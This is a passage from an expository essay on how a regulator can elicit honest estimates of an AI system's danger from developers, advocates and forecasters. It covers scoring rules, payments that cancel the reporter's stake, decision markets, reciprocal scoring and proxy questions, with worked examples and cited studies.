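= K × 0.001298

so K has to be about $770 billion. The quadratic score responds to the difference between two probabilities, which is tiny here, whereas the logarithmic score responds to their ratio, which is three. Both scores are much cheaper to use on likelier events. If the two numbers had been 0.3 and 0.1, the quadratic score would have needed a scale of $25 billion and the logarithmic score one of $6.5 billion.

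Under the logarithmic score, a developer that reports a probability of exactly zero owes an infinite amount if the system proves dangerous. Singh and colleagues note that such scores discourage people from calling an event impossible. But nobody can collect an infinite fine, or even the finite ones in this example. If the system proved dangerous, the developer would owe about $4.5 trillion after an honest report and $5.3 trillion after the lie, so a developer that could pay neither would lose nothing extra by lying.

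These scales also deter only developers whose probability is 0.003 or higher. A developer whose probability is 0.0011 has to lower its report by just 0.0001, and deterring that lie takes a scale of about $206 trillion under the logarithmic score and $100,000 trillion under the quadratic. At any scale, some developers just above the threshold will still gain by lying.

These calculations assume that reporters care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, a 2026 paper, points out that a score that rewards honesty from people indifferent to risk may not reward it from others. In its example, an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, which a cautious analyst might prefer.

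A stake in the event itself causes a related problem, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examine in lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. Suppose money would be worth half as much to a developer if its system proved dangerous, perhaps because creditors would take most of it. Even if the developer had no stake in the regulator's decision, it would do best under a proper scoring rule by stating half the odds of danger that it believes.

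### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, removes the stake instead of trying to outweigh it. The regulator chooses a proper scoring rule and works out what each possible decision is worth to the reporter. It then takes the report, makes the decision and waits for the outcome. Finally, it pays the score minus the value of the decision to the reporter:

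payment = score − value of the decision to the reporter

reporter's total = payment + value of the decision = score

The decision no longer affects the reporter's total, so even a small score is enough to make the honest report best. Boutilier also proves that every payment that makes honest reporting best has this form. The regulator can use any proper score but has to subtract the stake.

In the example, subtracting the stake means that the developer must receive $1 billion more from the regulator under restriction than under permission. The regulator can choose who bears the cost. The table leaves out the small accuracy score.

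| Version | Payment if restricted | Payment if permitted | Developer's total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for permission | 0 | −$1 billion | 0 |
| Split the cost | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Pay for restriction | $1 billion | 0 | $1 billion |

All three versions encourage honesty equally, but a developer will volunteer for only some of them. Under what Boutilier calls *weak participation*, an honest reporter never expects to pay the regulator. Under *strong participation*, an honest reporter does at least as well as it would under its favourite decision, so it has no reason to stay silent and hope the regulator chooses that decision.

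Only the last row meets either standard. Under any rule that does, an honest developer just above the threshold must end up with about as much money as one just below it. Otherwise, the developer on the worse-off side could gain by lying. If the developer below the threshold keeps the $1 billion it makes from releasing its system, the regulator has to pay the one above it about $1 billion for accepting a restriction.

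That may still be a good bargain, because under the costs assumed earlier ($10 billion for wrongly restricting a safe system and $9.99 trillion for permitting a dangerous one), permitting this developer's system costs society an expected $20 billion more than restricting it. But a company could build a system it knows to be dangerous, admit it and collect $1 billion. Boutilier's model doesn't cover reporters who can change the outcome themselves.

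A regulator with legal power over releases can avoid this by making the report compulsory and charging for permission to release. But the charge then takes the whole value of the release, so developers have little reason to build even a safe system. Splitting the cost reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

The developer doesn't need to know the threshold in advance. The regulator can publish the score and promise to subtract the value of whatever it decides, as long as the developer can check the decision afterwards. Keeping the threshold secret without this subtraction only weakens the reason to lie. A developer that thinks its honest number is probably a little too high will still report a lower one.

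### When the regulator knows the stake only roughly

To use Boutilier's rule, the regulator needs to know what permission and restriction are each worth to the reporter, both if the system is safe and if it is dangerous. If the regulator knows each of these values only to within a range of width δ, the reporter can gain at most 2δ by lying. This limit falls to δ if the regulator uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint.

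Even a good estimate of what permission is worth to an AI developer may leave too strong an incentive to lie. Suppose the regulator knows that the value is between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion, and subtracts $1 billion to offset it. If the true value is $1.2 billion, the developer still gains $200 million from a lie that wins permission. To deter that lie when the developer actually holds a prior of 0.003, the accuracy score needs a fifth of the earlier scale, which is still $50 trillion for the quadratic score and about $154 billion for the logarithmic one.

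If the true value is $0.8 billion, the developer earns more from restriction than from permission, so a developer that believes the probability is 0.0005 gains by reporting one above 0.001. When a developer warns about its own system, the regulator would then have to wonder whether the company just wants the money.

Boutilier argues that decision-makers usually have some idea of what the reporter stands to gain. A chief strategy officer knows roughly what a division head would gain from a new product, and a regulator can likewise look at a developer's accounts and sales forecasts. But the developer has reason to distort those figures too, exaggerating the value of permission if the regulator compensates it for restriction and playing it down if the regulator charges for permission. In a 2011 working paper, Boutilier mentions preliminary results suggesting that a decision-maker who always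 takes the best-looking action can't generally get people to report both their stakes and their forecasts honestly.

Boutilier therefore advises using experts whose interests match the decision-maker's, whose stakes are small, or who are required to report. He also recommends penalizing lies most heavily near the points where the decision changes. A false report does no harm if it doesn't change the decision, and little harm if the reporter's true probability is close to the threshold. Permitting a system costs society an expected $1 billion more than restricting it if the developer's true probability is 0.0011, and $20 billion more if it is 0.003.

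Asking several experts who have a stake in the decision multiplies the cost. In a market version of the scheme, each expert can revise the previous forecast and takes over the payment owed to the previous forecaster. The sponsor then pays for only one forecast if the experts have no stake in the decision, but when they do, Boutilier finds no way to avoid a subsidy that grows with the number of experts.

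Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary prediction markets resist manipulation. Boutilier cites theoretical work by Hanson and Oprea in which a manipulator makes a market more accurate, because the chance to profit from false prices attracts better-informed traders. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) cites an experiment in which manipulated prices persisted for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders. A market on the danger of a single AI system would probably have few traders.

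### What no payment can prevent

Wüthrich and colleagues ask how much a decision-maker can achieve without knowing any expert's stake in the decision. In their main example, a city consults experts on the chance of a severe flood before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some experts own land that barriers would devalue, and others have ties to construction companies.

One expert and a quadratic score are enough to show why some manipulation always survives. Suppose the decision moves by L for each unit of stated probability, and each unit of the decision is worth S to the expert. A lie of size e brings the expert S × L × e and costs K × e². For a small enough lie the square is always the smaller of the two, so some lie pays. The best one is

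e = S × L/(2K)

and it moves the decision by

L × e = S × L²/(2K)

Doubling the budget halves the damage, but making the rule half as steep reduces it to a quarter.

Their theorem extends this to any number of experts and any payment that rewards honesty when nobody has a stake. It also covers regulators that depart from their preferred decision rule in order to discourage lying. When stakes are small, there are always some beliefs for which the decision misses its target by at least roughly

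1/16 × (total stake/budget) × sensitivity

where *sensitivity* measures how strongly the target decision responds to changes in the experts' beliefs. It is zero only if the target ignores those beliefs.

A permit-or-restrict rule is the worst case, because the decision jumps at the threshold. For a jump of size d, the theorem guarantees an error of at least d/16 for some beliefs, however large the budget and however small the stake. If restriction counts as 1 and permission as 0, d is 1, so the chance of restriction will be wrong by at least 1/16 for some beliefs. The error can be much larger, as in the developer's case above, where the lie changes the decision completely.

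Wüthrich and colleagues also design a near-optimal payment. An ordinary quadratic score puts much of its incentive on parts of the scale where the decision hardly changes, such as between 0.6 and 0.7 when the regulator would restrict the AI system at either number. Their *adaptive payment* spreads half of its incentive evenly and concentrates the other half where the decision responds most to the report. For a family of decision rules made of straight-line segments without jumps, its worst-case error matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts.

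Adding experts also helps if the total stake and budget stay the same, because each expert then has less influence on the average. A panel of developers doesn't meet that condition. If each new developer brings another $1 billion stake, the total stake grows as fast as the panel, and the extra members don't reduce manipulation. Adding disinterested experts does reduce it, even though the same budget is split among more people.

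### Bribed experts

A regulator can do better when its experts have no stake of their own but an interested company might bribe them. Wüthrich and colleagues show that a large enough budget can then eliminate manipulation, provided the decision rule has no jumps and the decision never falls to zero.

A briber, by contrast, has to pay for its influence. In the model, the company promises each expert an amount for every dollar the city spends, including money the city would have spent anyway. The company therefore pays even a small bribe on all of the spending, while the bribe raises that spending only slightly. If the accuracy payments are large enough, even the first dollar of bribes costs the company more than it brings in.

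Suppose the city plans to spend $30 million plus $100 million times the experts' average probability of a flood, and a construction company earns 5% of the spending. With one expert, a budget of $100 million is enough to prevent bribery. With 20 experts, $5 million is enough, and with 100 experts, $1 million is enough. Under the $5 million budget, an expert who states a probability of 0.9 receives about $125,000 if the flood comes and $50,000 if it doesn't.

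A developer that offers consulting work to an AI safety panel may resemble this company, except that it could pay for the report instead of the decision. The model doesn't cover such bribes, which cost less because the developer pays only for answers it likes. Keeping individual reports confidential makes the deal hard to enforce, but it also removes the public embarrassment that may restrain biased ski judges.

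Wüthrich and colleagues tested the adaptive payment in a simulation based on data from real loans in Uganda. Farmers in four villages applied for loans of about $80, and their neighbours estimated how likely each was to repay. Of the 79 borrowers, 85% repaid in full. The field study didn't use the adaptive payment, so the researchers simulated lenders that did, with a briber who could gain 10% of each loan.

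In the simulation, a lender earns 20% on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount otherwise. Lending the maximum to everyone earns an average profit of 2% of the maximum loan. The next table shows the results, after paying the experts, for the best version of the rule at each panel size.

| Experts per borrower | Profit as a share of the maximum loan | Return on money lent |
|---|---|---|
| None, lend to everyone | 2.0% | 2.0% |
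| 10 | 1.86% | 1.88% |
| 500 | 3.75% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 5.67% |

With ten experts, the advice pays for itself only if the lender makes the loan size less responsive to it. If the lender reduces the slope of the rule from 2.5 to 1, it does better than it would by lending to everyone. A lender with few experts therefore gains by relying on them less.

The simulation sets the budget high enough for the theorem to guarantee honesty and then assumes honest reports, so it can't show how people would behave. It is also unrealistic to consult 500 neighbours about an $80 loan. Loan defaults are common and soon become visible, whereas an AI catastrophe would be rare and the regulator might never learn whether a restricted system was dangerous.

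### Making restrictions rise gradually

Since a sudden jump in restrictions encourages the most manipulation, the regulator could increase restrictions gradually with the stated prior. Suppose it limits the share of customers a developer may serve, and revenue, benefits and harm all fall in proportion to that share. The restriction rises linearly from none at a stated prior of 0 to a complete ban at 0.002, so a stated prior of 0.001 halves the number of customers.

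The table compares this rule with the sharp threshold for a developer with $1 billion at stake. Both use the logarithmic score at a scale of $770 billion. Each loss is society's expected loss relative to the best decision.

| Held prior | Sharp rule | Loss | Prior stated under the gradual rule | Restriction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | permit | 0 | 0.0003 | 15% | $0.8 billion |
| 0.0015 | permit | $5 billion | 0.0009 | 45% | $2.7 billion |
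| 0.002 | permit | $10 billion | 0.0012 | 61% | $3.9 billion |
| 0.0025 | permit | $15 billion | 0.0015 | 76% | $3.6 billion |
| 0.004 | restrict | 0 | 0.004 | 100% | 0 |

Under the sharp rule, every developer whose held prior is between 0.001 and 0.003 states a number just under 0.001 and gets full permission. Under the gradual rule, developers with held priors up to about 0.0026 understate them by around 40%, but those with higher held priors still state higher numbers and face tighter restrictions. Developers with held priors above that level report honestly. The regulator therefore learns more under the gradual rule and makes smaller mistakes.

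The gradual rule does worse for safer systems. It restricts the developer whose estimate is 0.0005, although the regulator's own cost ratio implies that this developer's system should be sold without limits. Even if everyone were honest, the gradual rule would cost society up to $1.25 billion for a single system, while the sharp rule would cost nothing. A regulator that expects most developers to be well below the threshold might reasonably keep the sharp rule.

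A gradual rule doesn't make the payments affordable either. The adaptive payment suits this rule well because the decision changes only on a short stretch of the scale, where the payment gives about 42 times as strong an incentive as a quadratic score with the same budget. But limiting the lie to 0.0005 for a developer whose actual estimate is 0.0015 would still cost about $12 trillion, compared with $500 trillion for the quadratic score.

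Partial restriction may not be possible anyway. Serving half as many customers might halve the harm from ordinary misuse, but a single stolen copy of the model could still cause a catastrophe. Publishing a model's weights is all or nothing. Decisions about testing are easier to make gradual, and under Kaur's formula the number of clean test prompts a developer needs already rises smoothly with the prior.

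When a decision must be yes or no, the regulator could restrict the system with a probability that rises with the stated prior. Boutilier suggests a version in which better decisions are more likely but never certain, and argues that steep enough payments could then secure honest reports. The later theorem by Wüthrich and colleagues rules out complete honesty when the regulator doesn't know the stakes. Such a lottery would also sometimes require the regulator to release a system it believed was too dangerous, which would be very hard to defend if the system then caused harm.

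The temptation to abandon a gradual rule is just as serious. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study a decision-maker who uses data that people can inflate, such as a bank that relies on credit scores. People differ in how easily they can game the data, and they game it more when the decision depends on it more. In one example, she would give the data a weight of 1 if nobody gamed it. If she keeps adjusting to the gaming she sees, she settles at 0.7, but she would make more accurate decisions by committing to 0.6.

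A weight of 0.6 reduces gaming, which makes the data reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.75, so the decision-maker has to keep ignoring information that she could use. An AI regulator would face the same pressure whenever a developer reported 0.0015 and the regulator concluded that the true number was higher. If developers expect the regulator to react with a complete ban, they will report as they would under a sharp rule, even though the official rule is gradual.

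Another approach keeps the sharp rule but makes the threshold stricter. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes earlier research in which the best test has a pass mark above the true standard, so that even qualified candidates have to exert themselves to pass. In the AI example, with the same $770 billion logarithmic score, the regulator could permit only systems with stated priors below about 0.00011. Only a developer whose actual prior is below 0.001 would find it worthwhile to state a number that low. The decisions are then exactly right, but this depends on the regulator knowing that permission is worth $1 billion. A developer with more at stake would state such a number even if its actual prior were somewhat above 0.001. And a developer that honestly stated 0.0005 would face a restriction while less honest competitors got permission.

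### Advocates and stakes without a price

Boutilier's rule is even harder to apply to advocates, because a regulator can't look up what a restriction is worth to them. The regulator would also have to pay them each time it permitted a system. An advocacy group that took the money would look as if it had sold its consent, and many groups would refuse it.

Ordinary scores are also too weak to stop advocates from exaggerating. Suppose an advocate has a prior of 0.0005 and would give up $1 million to get the system restricted. Again, there is no test and the critical prior is 0.001. To stop this advocate from stating just over 0.001, the logarithmic score needs a scale of about $6.5 billion and the quadratic score needs one of $4 trillion. A group that believes thousands of lives are at risk might value the restriction at far more than $1 million.

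The fines for overstating would at least be easier to collect. At that scale, the false report costs the advocate about $3.3 million if the system is safe, and the advocate believes it almost certainly is. A developer that understates its prior usually gains a little and owes an enormous sum only after a catastrophe. So the same scoring rule restrains advocates more reliably than developers, if the regulator can eventually establish that a system was safe.

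Some advocates gain from making a statement even if it changes nothing. They may report a high number to show loyalty to a cause or reassure donors, and an employee may report a low one to show confidence in the company. Moderate payments for accuracy may counter this motive, because the reporter isn't giving up a decision worth billions. Econlib (2013) reports that small payments narrowed the partisan gap by about 55% in one experiment by Bullock and colleagues and 60% in the other.

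However, Bullock and colleagues warn that such payments don't stop people from giving the answer that favors their side when they are unsure of the right one. Nobody on an AI panel knows the right answer, and paying panelists for answering "don't know" as well would give the regulator no number to use.

Agreement among advocates may also be weaker evidence than it looks. *Moral Inversion* (2026) models people who gain from endorsing a favoured account whether or not it is true. Under the paper's main condition, larger gains make a false consensus more likely and any observed consensus less reliable, even if everyone understands the incentives and reasons correctly. Outside that condition the effect can reverse, because people who discount public endorsements may keep learning from other evidence. When ten allied groups report the same high prior, or ten employees of one developer agree on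 a low one, a regulator should therefore ask what each would have lost by reporting a less extreme one.

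## Scoring priors when the outcome may never be observed

Payments for accuracy depend on the regulator eventually learning whether a system was dangerous and still being around to pay. If the regulator keeps an AI system off the market, nobody finds out what it would have done. A catastrophe may leave nobody to make or collect the payments. A stated prior can also change the outcome it predicts, as when a warning persuades a developer to add safeguards. Any of these problems can lead a forecaster to misstate her prior even if she has no outside stake.

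### When a restriction hides the answer

Suppose nobody has tested the system, so the critical prior is 0.001. The regulator hires a forecaster with no outside stake and promises her a quadratic score of up to $10,000, but pays only if the system goes on sale, because otherwise there is no outcome to score. She holds a prior of 0.003. If she states it, the regulator restricts the system and she earns nothing, but if she states 0.0009, the regulator permits it and she expects about $9,970. Fining her for inaccuracy instead of rewarding accuracy reverses the bias, because she can avoid any fine by stating a number high enough to keep the system off the market.

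With a single forecaster, the regulator can solve the problem by paying a flat fee when it restricts. It sets the fee at $9,990, which is what an honest forecaster at the critical prior of 0.001 would expect to earn under permission. A forecaster who holds 0.003 can then expect to lose about $20 by understating it enough to get permission, and one who holds 0.0005 can expect to lose about $5 by overstating it enough to cause a restriction. But the fee is the same for every stated prior above 0.001, so the regulator can't tell whether the forecaster holds 0.003 or 0.3. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) works out which payments encourage honesty under any given decision rule, and this fee is a simple case of its result. Both the paper and this example assume that the forecaster cares only about the payment.

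Paying forecasters in a way that rewards honesty is harder when there are several of them. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which have a separate prediction market for each possible action and cancel all bets on the actions not taken. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that traders in such a market can gain by overstating a worse action's chance of success or understating a better one's.

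Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market forecasts are a 2/3 chance for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar bets and pays her nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she can expect a reward for having corrected the solar forecast.

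The same thing can happen with an AI system. Suppose the market puts the probability of danger at 0.10 and a trader believes it is 0.003. If she honestly reports 0.003, the regulator still restricts the system and she earns nothing. If she reports 0.0009 instead, the regulator permits it. With a $10,000 quadratic score, she then expects to earn about $94 for improving on the market's forecast.

### Permitting a feared system at random

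Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honest forecasts about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen, regardless of the forecasts. The decision-maker must also divide each score by the probability it gave to the action it took. If a regulator has a 1% chance of permitting a system, for example, it pays 100 times the usual score when it does permit it. A trader's expected payment is then the same as if the regulator always permitted the system, so she gains nothing by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

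The lottery is very expensive for a system that people seriously fear. Suppose, as before, that wrongly restricting a safe system costs society $10 billion and permitting a dangerous one costs $9.99 trillion. If the probability of danger is 0.10, permission costs an expected $990 billion more than restriction, so a 1% chance of permission costs $9.9 billion. Reducing the chance to one in a million lowers this to $990,000, but a score of up to $10,000 then becomes a payment of up to $10 billion. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes how making bad actions very unlikely makes the payments highly variable and exposes the decision-maker to large losses.

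A lottery is easier to defend when the probability of danger is close to the threshold. If that probability is 0.0011, a 1% chance of permission costs society about $10 million. The regulator could reduce the cost further by using the lottery for a limited release, such as access for a few hundred monitored customers, though that would reveal only harms that show up on a small scale. Even a full release might not soon show whether the system is dangerous, because a dangerous system can operate for years before anything goes wrong.

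Uncertainty about other forecasters' answers can sometimes replace the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker can use a fixed rule if the forecasters report without seeing each other's answers, because each then has to allow for every possible decision. This would work badly on an AI panel if everyone already knew that most members wanted a restriction.

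### Paying for a recommendation

The regulator could ask an expert which action to take instead of what the consequences of each would be. Chen and colleagues show that with a single expert this removes the need for a lottery, but the form of the payment still matters. An expert who is paid for predicting what follows from the recommended action will recommend the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives the example of a good action with several equally likely outcomes and a bad action with a certain outcome. Under the quadratic score, the expert recommends the bad action. With AI, restriction is the predictable choice, since a system that nobody uses can't cause a catastrophe.

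Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, the payments that avoid this problem amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. Each share might pay $1 per unit of value the project produces. If the price rises with the number of shares, the expert buys until the next share costs more than they expect it to pay, so the number bought reveals the project's expected value. Payments of this kind cannot also reward the expert for revealing other details, such as the probability of one particular outcome.

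For a permit-or-restrict decision with known costs, the expected value may be enough. Under the costs above, an expert who values permission at $5 billion must think the probability of danger is 0.0005. But if the expert recommends restriction, the project's value is zero whether the probability is 0.003 or 0.3, so the regulator again can't tell how far the probability is above the threshold.

The shares could be small. A one-millionth share in the decision to permit the system would earn $10,000 if the system were safe and cost $9.99 million if it were dangerous. That might be enough incentive for an expert with no outside stake. When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting anyone sell shares short, because a short-seller profits when the project goes badly.

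### Predictions that change the outcome

People other than the regulator may also react to a forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models two ways this can happen. In one, the probability of the event moves towards the forecast, as when a prediction of high inflation makes people buy early and pushes prices up. If the original probability is p, the forecast is q and α measures how strongly people react, then

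new probability = αq + (1 − α)p

A forecaster paid by the quadratic score does best by stating

q = p − α(1 − 2p)/(2 − 4α)

or zero if this is negative. The formula holds for small p when α is below one half. She understates the probability because her forecast makes the event rarer, and she can expect a better score on a rarer event. With α at 0.1, someone who starts from a probability of 0.10 states 0.05, and anyone who starts below about 0.056 states zero. In the running example, that is everyone except the second advocate.

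In Chan's other model, confident forecasts make events less predictable, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. An AI developer that becomes careless after hearing that its system is safe fits this model better. In this model, forecasters overstate small probabilities. A regulator would have to know how people will react to forecasts before it could tell which way the forecasts are biased. Chan proves that in both models no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast best, unless the original probability is 0, one half or 1.

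Audits reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. Chan assumes that an auditor is more likely to catch a bigger lie. If α is 0.1 and the second developer holds a prior of 0.004, the penalty must be about 120 times the largest accuracy payment to get it to state at least 0.0036, even with the most effective audits the model allows.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat salary instead of rewarding accuracy, and penalising her if an audit finds a false report. She gains nothing by influencing the outcome, and honesty minimises her risk of a penalty. But the auditor must be able to recognise a false report, and Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. A flat salary also doesn't offset any outside stake the forecaster has. The regulator can reduce the problem by keeping individual forecasts confidential until the period they cover ends, although people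 can still react to the regulator's decision.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

If a catastrophe would stop all payments, an ordinary score rewards forecasters for reporting a zero probability of catastrophe, whatever they believe. Under the quadratic score, for example, a forecaster who reports probability q is paid 1 − q² if no catastrophe happens and nothing otherwise, so she earns the most when q is zero. Scoring also works poorly for forecasts about the distant future, because few people will put much effort into a forecast that pays in 2100.

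*Reciprocal scoring* pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with good track records, dividing them into separate teams and rewarding each person for being close to the other team's median. The regulator can pay as soon as both teams have answered, without waiting to see what the system does. It can also ask how dangerous a system would be if permitted and then restrict it, because the payment doesn't depend on the system's behavior.

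The obvious weakness is that forecasters can agree on a number without thinking about the question. In an example by Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick internet search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Once they have settled on any of these answers, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will always do the careful modelling, and expect careful modelling to lead everyone to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

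Karger and colleagues discuss several other ways the method can fail. Forecasters may adjust their answers to match a bias they expect in others, or cheat by coordinating with a friend on the other team. They may also ignore something that only they know, since the other team's answer won't reflect it. Larger teams help with this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the whole team has a 0.5% chance of missing it. Team size doesn't help with a flaw known only to a developer's engineers, so the regulator would have to give both teams the evidence before they forecast.

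### What the two studies found

The first study was a randomised experiment in June 2021. Its 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. Some competed for $100 prizes based on real outcomes, and others for the same prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table gives median errors on a scale where lower is better and one unit is a standard deviation in the control group.

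| Basis for prizes | People | Error of central estimates | Error of whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Real outcomes (the superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on central estimates and slightly worse, by a statistically significant margin, on the whole range. Both groups beat the control group. However, the participants were predicting a panel of superforecasters who were competing on real outcomes and so had a direct reason to be accurate. The experiment doesn't show what happens when two panels have only each other to predict.

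The second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19, with and without 13 possible policies. Nobody could ever check most of these estimates, because the government wasn't going to adopt each policy in turn. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

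Although the forecasters agreed, their forecasts were too low. Across both teams, the median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual tolls were just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, with an average difference of 15%. A 15% distortion would matter little for an AI prior, where honest people can differ a hundredfold, but these forecasters had no outside stake.

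### Two camps predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring works only if forecasters expect each other to aim at the truth. If developers and advocates predict each other's forecasts, a developer has to guess what the advocates will say, which depends on what they expect developers to say. Any number the two sides settle on is then stable, whether or not anyone believes it. If the regulator instead pairs two teams of developers, they can all state 0.0001, collect the full accuracy payment and help get the system permitted.

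Mixing the camps within each team doesn't solve this either. Suppose each team has seven developers and five advocates, and everyone expects the others to state the number that suits their side. The other team's median will then be a developer's number, so even an advocate scores best by predicting it. The result depends on which side has more seats, as it does with an ordinary median.

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration showed that understanding the other side isn't enough to bring sceptics and concerned forecasters together. Its participants might have won prizes for predicting each other's forecasts while still disagreeing about the danger.

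Reciprocal scoring has one advantage for small probabilities. Because the target is another team's number instead of a rare event, the regulator can score the distance between a forecast and that number on a log-odds scale. Suppose the other team's median is 0.004 and a forecaster states 0.001. With $1,000 at stake, the ordinary squared difference costs her less than a cent. If the regulator instead charges $1,000 times the square of the distance measured in factors of ten, the same error costs her about $360, which is enough to make a disinterested forecaster careful.

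### Neutral panels

The regulator can avoid much of this trouble by getting the prior from a panel of forecasters with good records and no stake in the decision. Developers and advocates would give the panel test logs, incident reports and arguments. They could still mislead the panel by withholding evidence, but they couldn't change the result just by stating a more extreme prior.

Panels already forecast AI risk, although they don't decide whether anyone may release a system. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and specialists for its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. The two groups remained far apart, with superforecasters giving a median probability of about 2% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI experts giving 12%.

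The institute's current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys more than 300 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, 20 of the experts, about 6%, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. That is too few to move a median far, but a regulator would probably want to exclude any expert from a decision about their own employer. In the first three surveys, forecasts of AI progress by computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed about as often as chance would predict, which suggests that excluding one group might not change much.

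In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the median estimates were 0.08% and 1%. A regulator that uses such a panel therefore has to specify how fast it assumes AI will progress. It would also have to ask about the particular system, since these forecasts cover all of AI.

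Questions about other people's opinions are easy to misread. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake. Someone could be nearly certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario without giving that scenario a 23% chance. A regulator using reciprocal scoring likewise needs to distinguish a panelist's prediction of the panel's median from the panelist's own prior.

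Agreement within a neutral panel can also reflect a shared mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* and suggest pairing reciprocal questions with questions whose answers will soon be known. The regulator could then check whether the people who predict the panel's answers well are also good at predicting real events.

### Scoring questions that have answers

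A *proxy question* is about something observable that is relevant to the danger, such as whether similar systems will cause a serious incident within a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record of forecasting artificial general intelligence itself. Such tournaments can expose errors that forecasters share. The review cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems.

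LEAP already includes both short-term and long-term questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes its eighth survey, which included questions about near-term progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and about artificial general intelligence and AI's effect on society by 2040. In a study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of harm from 24 AI risks. Their estimates of harm over the next five years will be easier to check than forecasts for 2100.

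A good proxy is an event whose outcome would change people's expectations about the danger. Karger and colleagues measure this with an *evidence ratio*. Each forecaster gives two probabilities of catastrophe, one if the proxy event happens and one if it doesn't. The ratio is the difference between the two average answers, divided by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each case. If the averages are 0.016 and 0.001 and the typical disagreement is 0.005, the ratio is 3. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would have a ratio close to zero.

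The proxy should also be something the regulator will observe whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting* proposes eliciting forecasts of such a proxy and then choosing the action that looks best, without a lottery. For a new AI system, the proxy could be incidents involving similar systems already on sale. But the parties shouldn't be able to control the proxy's outcome, and a developer might hide an incident that would worsen its score.

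### Honest answers where they are cheap

A developer can answer every scored question honestly and still misstate the prior that matters. Suppose the second developer thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious incident with similar systems within a year. It puts the probability that its own system is dangerous at 0.016 if there is an incident and at 0.001 if there isn't. Its held prior is therefore

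0.2 × 0.016 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.004

The regulator can score only the 20%, so the developer can report that figure honestly and divide the other two by 40. This gives a stated prior of 0.0001, which was just low enough to get the system permitted in the earlier example with a bad test result. If the regulator gives more weight to people who do well on proxy questions, the developer's good record makes its false prior more influential.

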